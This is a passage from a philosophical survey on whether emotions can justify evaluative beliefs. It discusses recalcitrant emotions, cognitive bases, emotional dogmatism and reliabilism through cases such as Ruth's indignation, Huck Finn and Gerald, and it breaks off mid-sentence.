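A perceptualist might borrow Brady's own explanation of why recalcitrant emotions are irrational. Fear captures and holds attention, so Ruth keeps listening to the engines for signs of a danger she has already ruled out. By her own judgement, she is wasting her attention. Tappolet thinks this explains too few cases. People's attention drifts away from what bores them, and someone slightly disgusted by a tiny bug in his salad may look away for a moment without wasting any attention. A stick that looks bent might also hold someone's attention, but that wouldn't make its looking bent irrational. Brady later added that an emotion inclines people to accept its evaluation and to act on it. Tappolet answers that the look of the stick also inclines people to believe it is bent, and that not every emotion inclines people to act. Her objections seem right, at least against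 the claim that attention or motivation explains why recalcitrant emotions in general are irrational.

Döring (2015), in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?*, denies that recalcitrant emotions violate any rational requirement. She takes these to be requirements of coherence, and she finds nothing incoherent in being afraid while judging that one is safe. Ruth becomes incoherent only if she lets the fear influence her reasoning or actions. If it leads her to conclude that the plane is dangerous while she still judges that it isn't, she violates the consistency principle, which forbids contradictory judgements. If it makes her cancel a trip that she judges she ought to take, she violates the enkratic principle, which requires people to do what they judge they ought to do. The same seems true of illusions. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines is not incoherent for still seeing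 them as unequal, but would be for betting that they are.

Döring argues that recalcitrant emotions *seem* irrational when they challenge a person's agential identity, which is roughly her idea of herself as an agent. Ruth may find her terror on planes humiliating because she thinks of herself as someone who goes by the evidence, whereas few people's idea of themselves depends on how two lines look. Döring says that perceptions can also pose such a challenge, and that the person breaks no rational requirement in either case. By contrast, *Identity-Based Irrationality and the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotions* (2026) treats an emotion as irrational, in a distinct sense, when the evaluations behind it conflict with beliefs and desires that are central to who the person is.

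Döring's reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it does less to explain the walker, whose idea of herself was probably never at stake. Döring would also need to say more than that fear of a harmless snake is wrong because it is unfitting. The way the Müller-Lyer lines look is inaccurate too, and nobody thinks the viewer should see them differently.

Tappolet replies that recalcitrant emotions can be irrational, while illusions are not, because emotional dispositions are plastic. D'Arms and Jacobson suggest that people have some rational control over what they feel. Tappolet thinks that this control is slight at the moment of feeling, but that people can change their emotional dispositions a good deal over months or years, through therapy or by living in a different environment. Even fears that seem innate depend partly on learning. Rhesus monkeys apparently have an innate disposition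 to fear snakes, but it develops only when a young monkey sees other monkeys react to snakes with fear. The eyes and ears change much less. Nobody can be obliged to do what she cannot do even indirectly, so it makes sense to ask people to improve their emotional dispositions but not to stop seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion.

Laasik describes what such an improvement might involve. In a documentary by Werner Herzog, the ski jumper Walter Steiner has a terrible fall and insists on jumping again in the same competition, because he thinks he may never overcome his fear otherwise. Laasik suggests that Steiner may also be trying to find out that his fear is mistaken, by putting himself in a situation where he could feel that it is.

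Tappolet's account explains why we criticise fears and not illusions, and it applies to every kind of emotion. But it moves the fault from the emotion to the disposition behind it. Suppose that Ruth has taken every course for nervous flyers and is still afraid on today's flight. We could not reasonably ask more of her, yet her fear conflicts with her judgement as much as before, and Helm and Brady would presumably still call it irrational. Conversely, if a month of exercises could cure people of the Müller-Lyer illusion, those who had not bothered to do them would not seem irrational, so the mere possibility of change is not enough to explain why we call such fears irrational.

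The two replies work better together. Döring is right that Ruth's fear is not incoherent in itself, and Tappolet is right that Ruth may have good reasons, many of them practical, to work on it. These points explain most of the impression that something is wrong with her fear, without supposing that the fear is a kind of judgement. A critic who says that the fear also violates a requirement of coherence needs more support than that impression.

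The walker's fear went away once she had identified the snake, and D'Arms and Jacobson note that people who sincerely stop believing in a danger usually stop being afraid. Laasik points out that many misperceptions are also easy to correct, and he warns against taking the Müller-Lyer illusion as typical. Something that looks green in poor light, for example, may look red when the light improves. But we correct the colour by looking again, whereas the walker relied on what she knew about snakes. Emotions respond to beliefs more readily than perceptions do. This makes recalcitrance weaker evidence for the perceptual theory than the comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests, though it does not refute the theory.

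### Huckleberry Finn

So far the emotion has been mistaken, but Tappolet notes that the judgement can be mistaken instead. Someone may feel afraid on a street at night while judging that there is nothing to fear, when the street is in fact dangerous. Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a moral example. Huck, a white boy, is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been raised to believe that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. As he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend. Huck then meets two armed men hunting for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

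Huck rightly sympathised with Jim while wrongly judging that he ought to hand him over. Strictly speaking, the sympathy and the judgement are compatible, since a police officer can feel sorry for a thief and still believe correctly that she ought to arrest him. The conflict is sharper if handing Jim over also strikes Huck as mean, which is a natural way to read the scene.

Huck's case shows why it would be a mistake to treat every recalcitrant emotion as a malfunction. Even if Brady's requirement exists, people can meet it by changing either the emotion or the judgement, and Huck would have done better to change his judgement. Döring says that an obligation to keep one's emotions in line with one's judgements would be counterproductive, and if Huck had done so, he would have handed Jim over. An emotion can correct a judgement only if it is partly independent of that judgement, and recalcitrance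 is good evidence of this independence.

The fact that an emotion defies one's judgement is not evidence that the emotion is accurate. Benbaji (2013), in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, describes Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and can't shake off her fear of a puppy that she knows to be harmless. Her fear persists because of what another dog did long ago. Similarly, readers know that Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim is right because they know that slavery is wrong, not because the sympathy persists.

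The novel also does not show that Huck's sympathy gave him moral knowledge, because he never comes to believe that he was right to protect Jim. An epistemic perceptualist can say that he had prima facie justification for believing it and did not use it. Someone else might reply that his moral beliefs were defeaters, which removed whatever support his sympathy provided. Whether they did depends on whether a belief must itself be justified to be a defeater. If it must, and if Huck had no good reason for the beliefs he absorbed from slaveholders, his sympathy may have supported the right conclusion. If any sincere belief can be a defeater, his moral beliefs removed that support.

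Huck could not settle the matter by trusting his emotions over his judgement, because his emotions conflict. He feels sympathy for Jim, but he also feels guilt, which presents helping Jim as wrong. Both emotions are strong and persistent. They differ in their grounds, since his sympathy responds to what capture would do to Jim, while his guilt rests on the belief that one person can own another.

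## Can an emotion justify a belief if it needs reasons itself?

Huck's sympathy and his guilt have different grounds, and people often ask about the grounds of an emotion before they trust it. If someone asks Ruth why she is indignant, she will say that Colin kept mocking the junior after the junior had gone red and stopped answering. If someone asks her why she sees Colin's tie as red, she might mention the light or her retinas, but these would explain her experience without giving her reasons for having it.

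This contrast leads to the main objection to epistemic perceptualism. Ruth's indignation seems to need reasons of its own, and she would cite the same facts to support both it and her belief that Colin acted wrongly. If those facts already show that he acted wrongly, it is hard to see what the indignation adds.

Critics have turned this into at least three arguments. They say that emotions depend on reasons and so can't provide immediate justification, that emotions would have to justify themselves, and that the cognitive base does all the justifying.

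### The why-question argument

"Why?" can ask for a cause or for a justification. A doctor who asks why a patient sees double wants a cause, whereas someone who asks Ruth why she is indignant usually wants to know whether she has good reason to be. The argument relies on this second use:

1. It makes sense to ask what justifies Ruth's indignation.
2. So her indignation can have or lack justification, depending on her grounds for it.
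3. If it lacks justification, it cannot justify her belief that Colin acted wrongly.
4. Support that depends on a further justification is not immediate.
5. So her indignation does not justify that belief immediately.

A perceptualist could reject step 2 and say that emotions, strictly speaking, never have or lack justification. Milona and Naar mention this as a natural reply in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*. But suppose Ruth had missed the meeting and was indignant because of a rumour she had every reason to distrust. Her indignation would give little support to a belief about Colin. A defender of the reply can say that her belief in the rumour is unjustified, but still has to explain why her indignation is such poor evidence.

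Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, points out that asking why someone feels an emotion is sometimes out of place. Nobody asks a mourner at a funeral why he is sad that a close relative has died. Mitchell thinks this is because we already take the grief to be sufficiently justified. But we seem to take it that way because everyone knows the reason for it. If the mourner had been relying on a baseless report of the death, his grief would be open to question like any other emotion.

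Mitchell also explains why such questions are so common in other cases. Fear presents a thing as dangerous to oneself, so a frightened person can be wrong about the thing or about its relation to her. A house spider, for example, is dangerous to flies but usually not to people. Every emotion also involves a felt approval or disapproval that ordinary sight lacks, and which can also be wrong. So people may ask "why?" because emotions have more defeaters than sight does, not because emotions are never enough to justify a belief. But this doesn't explain what sort of answer people expect. Someone who says that a tie is red can meet a doubt by pointing out that the light is good. If Ruth replied only that she had slept well and had nothing against Colin, her questioner would still want to know what Colin did.

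People expect the same sort of answer when they ask about the evaluative belief itself. Teroni and Deonna (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, consider a man who says he judged a remark offensive because it made him angry. His listeners will probably still ask what the speaker said, in what context and with what intention. By contrast, if someone asks why you think a ball is green, "I can see it" is a good answer.

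### Cowan's concession

Cowan accepts the conclusion of the why-question argument, granting that emotions depend on their cognitive bases and so do not, strictly speaking, provide immediate justification. But he argues that they can still *generate* justification for evaluative beliefs. Ruth's indignation supports her belief only if she has justification for thinking Colin mocked the junior. She does not also need justification for thinking mocking juniors is wrong, or for any other evaluative claim that would support her conclusion. Cowan compares this with the view that minds depend on brains but are something over and above them.

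This explains why "because I'm indignant" is a poor answer. The indignation depends on its base, so mentioning it alone doesn't explain what justifies it. Cowan adds that people who discuss values may expect one another to show understanding, which a report of a feeling doesn't do. He also distinguishes having a justification from being able to show that one has it. If someone keeps asking Ruth why the mockery justifies her indignation, she may end up saying "because it was wrong", which is circular. Most people would do no better if asked to defend the belief that two and two make four, but they are still justified in believing it.

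Cowan's claim that emotions need no evaluative support is harder to assess. In his example, James tells colleagues at a Christmas party intimate details about his partner and then feels guilty. Cowan lists commitments that may lie behind James's guilt, such as that his partner is deeply important to him and that trust is important in a relationship. He says none of these directly supports the proposition that James acted wrongly. Yet someone who believes trust is important and knows he has just betrayed it seems to have most of the reasons he needs for that conclusion before he feels anything.

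To show that even non-emotional experiences can depend on reasons, Cowan describes a detective who has dismissed a suspect's alibi through a careless mistake. Given his other beliefs, the suspect then *seems* guilty to him. It makes sense to ask why she seems guilty to him, and his impression doesn't justify believing that she is. But Cowan takes his account of such impressions from the philosopher Matthew McGrath, who holds that they can at most pass on justification from the states that produced them, not generate it. If the same is true of emotions, they cannot generate the justification Cowan needs from them.

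### Would emotions justify themselves?

Mitchell discusses Brady's version of the self-justification argument, which begins with the neo-sentimentalist idea that judging Colin's act unjust is partly judging that indignation at it is appropriate. So if Ruth's indignation is a reason to judge that the act was unjust, it is also a reason to judge that her indignation is appropriate. Brady finds this absurd. Someone's fear of a dog, for example, is not by itself evidence that the fear is appropriate.

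Mitchell replies that Ruth's reason comes from how her indignation presents Colin's act, not from the mere fact that she is indignant. It presents the act as having a property that the act would have whether or not she was indignant. He adds that an emotion can involve a sense that it is appropriate, without any separate judgement. Ruth's disapproval feels called for by what Colin is doing. Some people with a phobia of spiders lack this sense, and experience their revulsion as a mere habit that spiders set off.

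A feeling of appropriateness can accompany a mistaken emotion as well as an accurate one, so it is weak evidence that the emotion is right. But the perceptualist may not need that evidence. Tappolet takes "appropriate" to mean accurate, and on that reading the argument shows only that Ruth's indignation gives her a reason to think her indignation is accurate. Likewise, if seeing a red tie gives someone a reason to believe it is red, it also gives her a reason to believe her experience of the tie is accurate. This isn't a special problem for emotions, though it may be a puzzle about how any experience can justify a belief.

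Someone could object that emotions are still at a disadvantage because, unlike visual experiences, they need justification. If an emotion can justify other states, it might seem able to give itself some justification too. Cowan responds that being able to confer a status on others need not mean being able to confer it on oneself. A judge can sentence other people but not herself, and a Catholic priest cannot hear his own confession. Ruth's belief does not strengthen her indignation in return either, since the belief's only support comes from the indignation. These replies seem sufficient. Ruth's indignation is reasonable because of what she saw and heard Colin do, and a perceptualist can say so without claiming that the indignation justifies itself.

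### The cognitive base as the justifier

A perceptualist who says this still has to explain how the cognitive base justifies the emotion. Teroni and Deonna compare several explanations, and most of them risk leaving the emotion with no role in justifying the belief.

Ruth might first judge that Colin is being unjust and then become indignant because of that judgement. In that case her indignation can't justify the judgement, because the judgement came first. Alternatively, as Müller and Massin think, the act might first strike her as unjust, and she might become indignant in response. The earlier impression would then support her belief, and the indignation would pass on that support without adding any.

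Teroni and Deonna call the remaining option the simple view. On this view, Ruth's indignation can be justified if she is aware of the natural features that make the act unjust. These are features one can describe without evaluating them, such as Colin's tone of voice, the junior's red face and the fact that Colin carried on. Ruth doesn't need a prior judgement or impression of injustice. This suits the perceptualist better, because the indignation can still be her first experience of the injustice.

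But the simple view has its own difficulty, which Santiago Echeverri calls the gap problem. Ruth's cognitive base presents a voice and a face, whereas her indignation presents an injustice, so it is unclear why awareness of the voice and face should justify the indignation. Echeverri's solution appeals to emotional dispositions. Teroni and Deonna illustrate this kind of solution with Jane, who gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had pushed her around or read her private emails, but not if he had stepped on her foot by accident or apologised at once. This pattern suggests that her anger is a response to the offence and not just to pressure on her foot. Similarly, Ruth's indignation is probably a response to injustice if she would also have been indignant had Colin passed round a humiliating photograph, but not if he and the junior had been rehearsing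 a sketch.

The solution works only if the disposition picks out the right cases. An employer who is indignant whenever a servant answers back may also have a stable disposition. To say that Ruth's disposition is better than his, we have to know which acts are unjust. Perhaps she doesn't need to know this herself for her indignation to be justified, but then its justification depends largely on a fact about her that she may be unaware of.

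Solving the gap problem would still leave another difficulty. If Colin's tone and the junior's red face can justify the indignation without a prior impression of injustice, perhaps they can justify the *belief* without one too. Teroni and Deonna connect this worry with T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of value, on which the features that make something good or bad provide the reasons, and its being good or bad is not a further reason. Treating Ruth's experience of injustice as additional support would then count the same reasons twice.

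The best reply they consider is that believing something is offensive requires being able to group it with other offensive things. Stepping on someone's foot, reading her emails and keeping her waiting for an hour at the doctor's have few natural features in common. They may form a group because each makes people angry, so that anger guides people in applying the concept of offensiveness. On this reply, awareness of the natural features is enough to justify Ruth's indignation, but she needs the indignation to get from those features to the belief.

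The reply is plausible as an account of how people learn evaluative concepts. It is less clear that someone who already has such a concept needs a new emotion each time she uses it. Ruth might have reached the same verdict calmly if she had already seen a dozen such meetings.

Mitchell offers a different reason to think that the natural features are not enough. A viewer can find a film scene sad before she notices what makes it sad, and part of a film critic's job is to point out the camera work or music that she missed. She seems to learn more from the emotion than she could work out from the features she has clearly noticed. An opponent of perceptualism can reply that she must have registered the other features unconsciously, and that they justified her belief. Perhaps they did, but she could hardly have used them as her reasons without the emotion.

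### When the base is not a perception

Milona and Naar think the mere existence of cognitive bases doesn't threaten perceptualism. Someone who fears a bear need not have thought about her reasons to avoid it before she became afraid. Perceptualism only requires that emotions give independent access to value, so her fear can depend on other states for access to the bear itself.

Ralph Wedgwood has argued that there is a deeper difference between emotion and perception. When someone sees a round jar, the jar's roundness helps explain their experience. When a mother arrives early at her son's school, sees other children mocking and pushing him, and becomes angry, Wedgwood thinks that what she sees and believes, together with her disposition to anger, completely explains her response, without any need to mention a value among the causes.

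Milona and Naar answer that vision also has intermediate causes, and they compare an emotion's cognitive base to the light on the retina. When the jar is seen from an angle, its opening casts a different pattern of light on the retina, but the viewer still sees it as round because the pattern is of a type that round openings produce. Similarly, the mother would also have been angry if the children had been taunting her son for being tall, so her anger depends on her perceptions being of a certain type. She might not have had perceptions of that type if there had been no reason to help him.

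Nobody thinks that the light on the retina makes sight redundant. Ruth's case differs because she is aware of Colin's voice and can cite it as a reason, whereas nobody is aware of the light on their retina as a pattern or can offer it as a reason. The comparison with sight may therefore answer Wedgwood but not Teroni and Deonna.

It also leads Milona and Naar to restrict their theory. They borrow a distinction from Kendall Walton, who holds that we really see things through photographs but not through drawings, because a camera records a scene mechanically while a drawing depends on what the artist believed. Milona and Naar propose that an emotion justifies a belief immediately only if its base has a similarly mechanical connection to its object. Perceptions and genuine memories qualify, but most beliefs do not. If Ruth had learnt of the meeting from an email, her indignation would not have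 justified her belief immediately. She would have had to combine it with her belief about what Colin did and infer that he acted wrongly, perhaps assuming that her emotions are a good guide when she has the facts right.

Milona and Naar do not find this result puzzling, but it limits perceptualism considerably. People learn of most wars, frauds and historical crimes from others, so their indignation at these events would not immediately justify any belief. Milona and Naar want to make an exception for imagination, so that someone can learn by imagining an act of cruelty even though there is no act for her to detect. They suggest that her emotion then presents what *would* be cruel, and that basic emotions may have evolved to respond to signs of value whether people see them or only imagine them.

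### Brady on attention and understanding

Brady denies that emotions are evidence for evaluative beliefs, but he still thinks they are useful. On his account, as Monteleone describes it in a review of Brady's *Emotional Insight* (2013), an emotion begins with a fast and fairly indiscriminate appraisal, which turns a person's attention to a possible danger or insult. The emotion then keeps her attention there, which leads her to look for facts that bear on whether the appraisal was right. Someone terrified of a lion notices its claws and teeth. Ruth may find herself going over the meeting on the train home, and realise she is troubled because the junior was in no position to answer back.

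On Brady's view, this search can give her an understanding of why Colin's action was wrong, which is better than merely knowing that it was. Brady thinks that a morally decent person needs such understanding, and that it also helps people regulate their emotions. Sight does not prompt the same search. Someone who sees that a tie is red doesn't usually feel any need to find out whether she is right.

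Until the search is complete, Brady allows the emotion to serve as a proxy for the real reasons. Once a person knows about the lion's claws and teeth, her fear adds nothing to the case for thinking it dangerous. That may be true, but it doesn't show that her fear was no evidence earlier. A witness's report of a robbery is evidence before the police find clear footage, even though it may add nothing afterward. Brady would presumably answer that any support the fear gave came from the claws and teeth all along. The disagreement is then about where the support comes from, and a modest perceptualist could agree with much of what he says about attention.

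Monteleone's main criticism is that attention doesn't always lead to understanding. A dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him may search hard, but only for reasons to blame the other driver. Brady treats such rationalisation as a second-best result of a sincere search, whereas Monteleone thinks the driver may not care about the truth at all. If so, it is an exaggeration to say that emotions themselves aim at understanding. More plausibly, they help people who already want to understand. Ruth will learn something from her evening on the train only if she is willing to find that she was unfair to Colin.

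### Inferentialism

In *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat*, Magalotti (2024) defends inferentialism, an alternative to both Brady's account and perceptualism. Inferentialism says that emotions give people reasons for belief, but that these reasons rest on further reasons. Magalotti divides emotional reasoning into two links, one from Ruth's perception of Colin to her indignation and one from her indignation to her belief. Perceptualists and inferentialists agree that the indignation is a reason for the belief, but they disagree about the first link. Perceptualists regard it as merely causal, while inferentialists think that Ruth's perception also makes her indignation rational, at least when all goes well. Inferentialists need not hold that emotions are judgements, since other kinds of state might also rest on evidence.

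Magalotti adapts an example from Catherine Elgin to show how an emotion could be a reason for a belief without being a foundation. Joan's department promotes her colleague Felix instead of her, and she is angry. Over the years, people have called his manner self-assured and hers aggressive, and have found promise in his drafts and faults in hers. Joan may be unable to identify this pattern even on reflection, but her anger responds to it. Her anger seems to give her some reason to believe that the decision was unfair, even though she already had all the evidence.

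Magalotti's argument for preferring inferentialism concerns people who have evidence that their emotions are unreliable. Joan's colleague Helena knows that she gets angry too easily, for example at bus drivers who are two minutes late in a snowstorm. But she has noticed the same unequal treatment that Joan noticed, and it makes her angry on Joan's behalf. Magalotti thinks that Helena may still use this anger as a reason. A perceptualist has to treat Helena's knowledge of her temper as undermining the anger's support, much as knowing that a gauge is faulty undermines its reading. An inferentialist can say that this anger rests on good evidence, and that general doubts about her temper do not always cancel the support. The example is persuasive, though a perceptualist might suspect that the support comes from the evidence about Joan and that Helena's anger adds very little.

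After his concession, Cowan is close to inferentialism. He says that an emotion may result from something like an inference from its base, and that the emotion justifies nothing if the base is bad. He keeps only the perceptualist claim that the emotion adds evaluative support that was not there before. He admits in a footnote that an evaluative *judgement* might arise just as easily from the same base and background commitments. If so, emotions would have no special role as evidence unless the way they feel gives them one.

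### The cost to the perceptualist

The strongest surviving form of the objection is therefore the one about the cognitive base, and it damages the regress argument for epistemic perceptualism. A premise of that argument is that non-moral beliefs alone never justify a moral belief. A perceptualist can still say that Ruth's chain of reasons ends in her indignation, since the indignation rests on Colin's voice and the junior's face and not on another moral belief. But the perceptualist has then allowed that awareness of purely natural features can justify a state that presents an act as unjust, and needs a reason to deny that the same awareness could justify the moral belief directly.

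She can't give that reason just by pointing out that Ruth's indignation led to her belief. Suppose another colleague at the meeting hears the same voice, sees the same red face and feels nothing. He says that Colin acted wrongly because Colin had humiliated someone who could not answer back. To defend the claim that moral knowledge depends on emotion, the perceptualist has to show that the colleague's belief has less support than Ruth's, or that he owes his ability to pick out those features to earlier emotions, his own or other people's.

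## Is reliability enough for justification?

Even if Ruth's indignation gives her something her unmoved colleague lacks, we still need to explain why a feeling like hers should count in favour of a belief when an itch or a daydream would not. Internalists appeal to how Colin's conduct seems to Ruth, because they think justification depends on what is accessible from the thinker's own point of view. Reliabilists think a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, so they appeal to how often people are right when they trust such feelings.

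### Dogmatism about emotions

The internalist explanation usually starts from a general principle about experience, known as phenomenal conservatism or dogmatism. In Michael Huemer's version, if something seems to a person to be so, and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. Harrison (2021), in *Affective Justification*, states a matching principle for emotions, called "emotional dogmatism". If an emotion makes it seem to someone that a thing has an evaluative property, and she has no defeaters, she has at least some justification for believing that it does.

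Seemings are distinct from beliefs, since the Müller-Lyer lines still seem unequal to people who believe they are equal. Dogmatists think seemings have a distinctive force. Someone who sees an orange on a desk has the impression that the orange is really there, and merely believing it is there doesn't feel like that. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* gives a similar account of emotions, on which they support beliefs as perceptual experiences do, by presenting the world as being a certain way. If that is right, Ruth can trust her indignation without first having a theory of justice or a record of her past successes.

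But many less respectable feelings also meet this condition. Suppose a man has a panic attack in a supermarket, and the whole aisle seems dangerous to him. If he has never heard of panic attacks and can think of no reason to doubt the feeling, he has some justification for believing that the aisle is dangerous. Peter Markie made the same objection to dogmatism about perception. In his example, two people panning for gold look at the same nugget. The expert recognises it as gold, while the novice wants gold so badly that it seems to him to be gold. According to dogmatism, both beliefs have the same prima facie support. Harrison takes an emotional case from Brady, in which a member of a hiring panel has a bad feeling about a candidate, who seems to her duplicitous.

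A dogmatist can accept these results and say they are less strange than they look, because the justification is slight and easily defeated. The man in the supermarket would lose his justification as soon as someone explained what was happening to him. Harrison replies with the case of someone who badly wants everybody to like her and has come to believe that anyone who remembers her name must be very fond of her. Whenever people use her name, she feels joy, and it seems to her that something very good has happened. As long as she knows that her joy comes from wishful thinking, she has a defeater. Later she forgets this, and according to the dogmatist her joy now justifies her belief. Harrison finds it odd that forgetting something should make a belief better justified. Huemer has suggested that a belief kept in memory must have been adequately justified when the person adopted it, but this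 doesn't help here, because each use of her name produces a new joy and a new belief.

The dogmatist could insist that forgetting makes a difference. Someone who has forgotten that her kitchen scales are faulty is not unreasonable to trust them. That seems true, but it mostly shows that she isn't to blame. The scales are no better a guide to the weight of the flour than before she forgot.

### Restricted versions

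Other dogmatists restrict the kind of seeming that can justify a belief. Elijah Chudnoff adds that the experience must make it seem to the person that she is aware of whatever makes the belief true. Someone looking at a cup from the side seems to be aware of the cup but not of the coffee in it, so her experience justifies believing that there is a cup, but not that it contains coffee.

Harrison argues that this restriction fails for emotions, however we understand what makes an evaluative belief true. If the evaluative property itself makes the belief true, Ruth qualifies because she seems to be aware of the injustice of Colin's act. But the interviewer also seems to be aware of the candidate's duplicity, so the restriction doesn't exclude her. If the natural features on which the value depends make the belief true, Ruth still qualifies, since she heard Colin's tone and saw the junior's face.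 But someone awestruck by a painting who hasn't noticed which colours or brushstrokes are responsible would have no justification for believing it is beautiful.

Markie holds that a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes from knowing how to recognise the thing in question. This gives the right result about the prospectors and about an interviewer whose suspicion comes from bias. But Markie thinks this know-how depends on background information, which would itself justify the belief. Harrison objects that this requirement is too demanding for ordinary people and that it leaves the feeling contributing little to the justification, the same problem that cognitive bases raised. Markie's version also makes justification depend on a seeming's origin, which the person may be unable to identify by introspection, so it gives up some of what made dogmatism an internalist theory.

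Carter's *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem* claims that any restriction will face a similar choice. Huemer meant his principle to cover perception, memory and intellectual intuition, so a perceptualist has to widen it to include emotions. Widening it makes the wishful prospector harder to exclude, but a principle strict enough to exclude him may exclude emotions too.

### Reliabilism about emotions

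On the reliabilist view, as Harrison formulates it, emotions can justify evaluative beliefs if and only if forming such beliefs on the basis of emotions is a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Carter supports a requirement of this sort by arguing that if emotions were no more accurate than wild guesses, they would not justify anything, however much they resembled perceptions in other ways. The requirement also explains the difference between the prospectors, since expertise is a reliable way of finding gold and wishing is not.

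It follows that an emotion may justify a belief in one person and not in another. Harrison describes an expert on canine behaviour who has learnt to fear just the dogs that are dangerous. Suppose she and a man who fears every dog meet a snarling dog. Their fear may feel exactly the same, and both are right about this dog. But he would have feared a harmless dog too, so only the expert's fear gives good support to the belief that this one is dangerous.

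Wedgwood's doubt about whether values help to cause emotions matters here if a reliable process needs a causal link to what it detects. Harrison replies that people reliably form true beliefs about square roots without causal contact with numbers, and that the features on which injustice depends, such as Colin's tone of voice, can certainly be causes.

A harder problem is to say which process has to be reliable. Ruth formed her belief once, and only a type of process can have a success rate, not a single event. What she did belongs to many types, such as trusting an emotion, trusting indignation, trusting indignation at the treatment of a junior colleague, and trusting an emotion after a good night's sleep. Suppose that her emotions in general mislead her half the time, but her indignation on behalf of junior colleagues is nearly always right. Her belief is then justified if we describe the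 process narrowly, but not if we describe it broadly. This is the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have called reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a principle for choosing the type.

We can't simply choose whichever description gives the verdict we want. If we describe the interviewer as trusting a suspicion that comes from bias, her process is clearly unreliable, but we may have picked that description only because we had already decided that her belief was unjustified. Nor can we make the description as narrow as possible. A type with a single instance is perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false, so every true belief would be justified. Reliabilists have suggested sorting processes by the evidence the person bases her belief on, or by the psychological procedure she follows. Harrison thinks a reliabilist about emotions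 can borrow whichever of these proposals works best, but this doesn't solve the problem.

### Moira and Gerald

The two theories disagree most sharply about people whose emotions are accurate without their knowing it, or convincing without being accurate.

Moira temps in offices, rarely for more than two weeks at a time. When she is indignant at how someone there treats a colleague, the treatment is nearly always unjust. She has never wondered how reliable her indignation is, and she has never found out, because she has always moved on before the grievance hearing or the resignation.

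Gerald owns a large estate in a country where everyone he respects thinks servants owe their employers silence. He is indignant when a servant answers back. The feeling is vivid, and it fits his other emotions, such as his admiration for servants who put up with harsh treatment. Nobody has ever given him a reason to question any of this.

According to the dogmatist, Moira and Gerald are in the same position. Something seems unjust to each of them and neither has any reason to doubt it, so each has some justification for believing it. This is plausible for Moira but hard to accept for Gerald. A dogmatist might reply that Gerald must have defeaters, if only because the servant who answers back gives him a reason for doubt. That is probably true in any real society. But Harrison discusses a similar case, of a racist to whom her own suspicions seem right, and points out that the objection requires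 only that a person without defeaters be possible.

The dogmatist could also accept that Gerald has some justification, and say that we are reluctant to admit it only because we disapprove of him morally. Harrison replies that many philosophers think people need justified beliefs, or knowledge, to act reasonably. Gerald's justification would then help make it reasonable for him to dismiss the servant. The dogmatist can't escape this by saying that Gerald has only a tiny amount of justification. Dogmatism was supposed to explain how people come to know that things are unjust, and an amount too small to matter in Gerald's case would also be too small to explain that knowledge.

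A reliabilist will want to say that Moira's belief is justified and Gerald's is not. But the verdict on Gerald depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced his belief, which is the generality problem. If he is also indignant at cheats and bullies among his equals, and usually right about them, his indignation as a whole may be reliable. The reliabilist has to assess his indignation at servants separately, and needs a reason for doing so.

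The verdict also seems harsh, since Gerald has done nothing careless. The new evil demon problem is a more extreme version of this worry. Epistemologists imagine people whose experiences are just like ours but whose beliefs are mostly false because a demon is deceiving them, and ask how those people could be less justified than we are. Harrison argues that the problem doesn't arise for emotions. If the demon's victim notices the same fangs and hissing as an ordinary person and feels the same fear, her fear could be inaccurate only if the demon had changed what deserves fear. But in the usual story the demon deceives the victim's senses, so she may be afraid of a snake that isn't there.

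Harrison also mentions a more promising answer, Alvin Goldman's distinction between weak and strong justification. A belief is weakly justified if the person formed it blamelessly, and strongly justified only if she formed it by a suitable process. Gerald's belief, like those of the demon's victims, would then be weakly but not strongly justified. This seems to me to end the dispute too quickly if it treats the two kinds as equally good.

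 Weak justification excuses Gerald, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree with him about servants.

Moira's case raises a different problem for reliabilists. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many philosophers, including some reliabilists, think Norman's belief is unjustified, because from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Moira's indignation might seem no better than a hunch either.

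Harrison offers an emotional case of the same kind, in which a woman buys coffee each morning from a randomly chosen shop. Some shops sell very strong coffee, which makes her nervous about the day ahead. By coincidence, nearly every time she drinks it she has something worrying to face, such as a performance review. Her nervousness is therefore reliable, but Harrison denies that it justifies her belief that the day will be worrying.

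Moira differs from Norman and the coffee drinker because she hears how a manager speaks and sees how people react, and she would calm down if she learnt that they were rehearsing a sketch. Requiring her to know that her indignation is reliable would be too strict, since small children learn about the world by sight without knowing that their eyes are reliable. John Greco's diagnosis of Norman fits these differences better. He thinks that a reliable process justifies a belief only if it is a stable part of the person's cognitive character, connected with her other beliefs and sensitive to evidence against it. Moira's indignation seems to meet this condition, while the coffee drinker's nervousness is accurate only by luck.

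### Carter's two skills

Carter also thinks that accuracy has to come from the person, which he argues requires two separate skills. He imagines Tim, who feels fear only when something is fearsome and admiration only when something is admirable. Tim always trusts his emotions, so his evaluative beliefs are true. But a benevolent demon secretly triggers these emotions at the right moments, and without the demon they would be wildly inaccurate. Carter concludes that Tim's beliefs are unjustified because he lacks *generative emotional skill*, the ability to respond to values with the right emotions.

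In a second story, a man has accurate emotions of his own but needs the demon's help to draw the right conclusions from them. Without that help, he would feel fear at something fearsome and conclude that it was funny or disgusting. He lacks *doxastic emotional skill*, the ability to form the true belief that corresponds to an emotion.

Carter follows Ernest Sosa in distinguishing a skill from a complete competence. A good driver keeps her skill when someone drugs her or the road is icy, but she has the complete competence only when she is in proper shape and in a suitable situation. An emotion is "apt" when it comes from a generative competence. Carter's proposal is that an emotion gives someone prima facie justification for a foundational evaluative belief if and only if:

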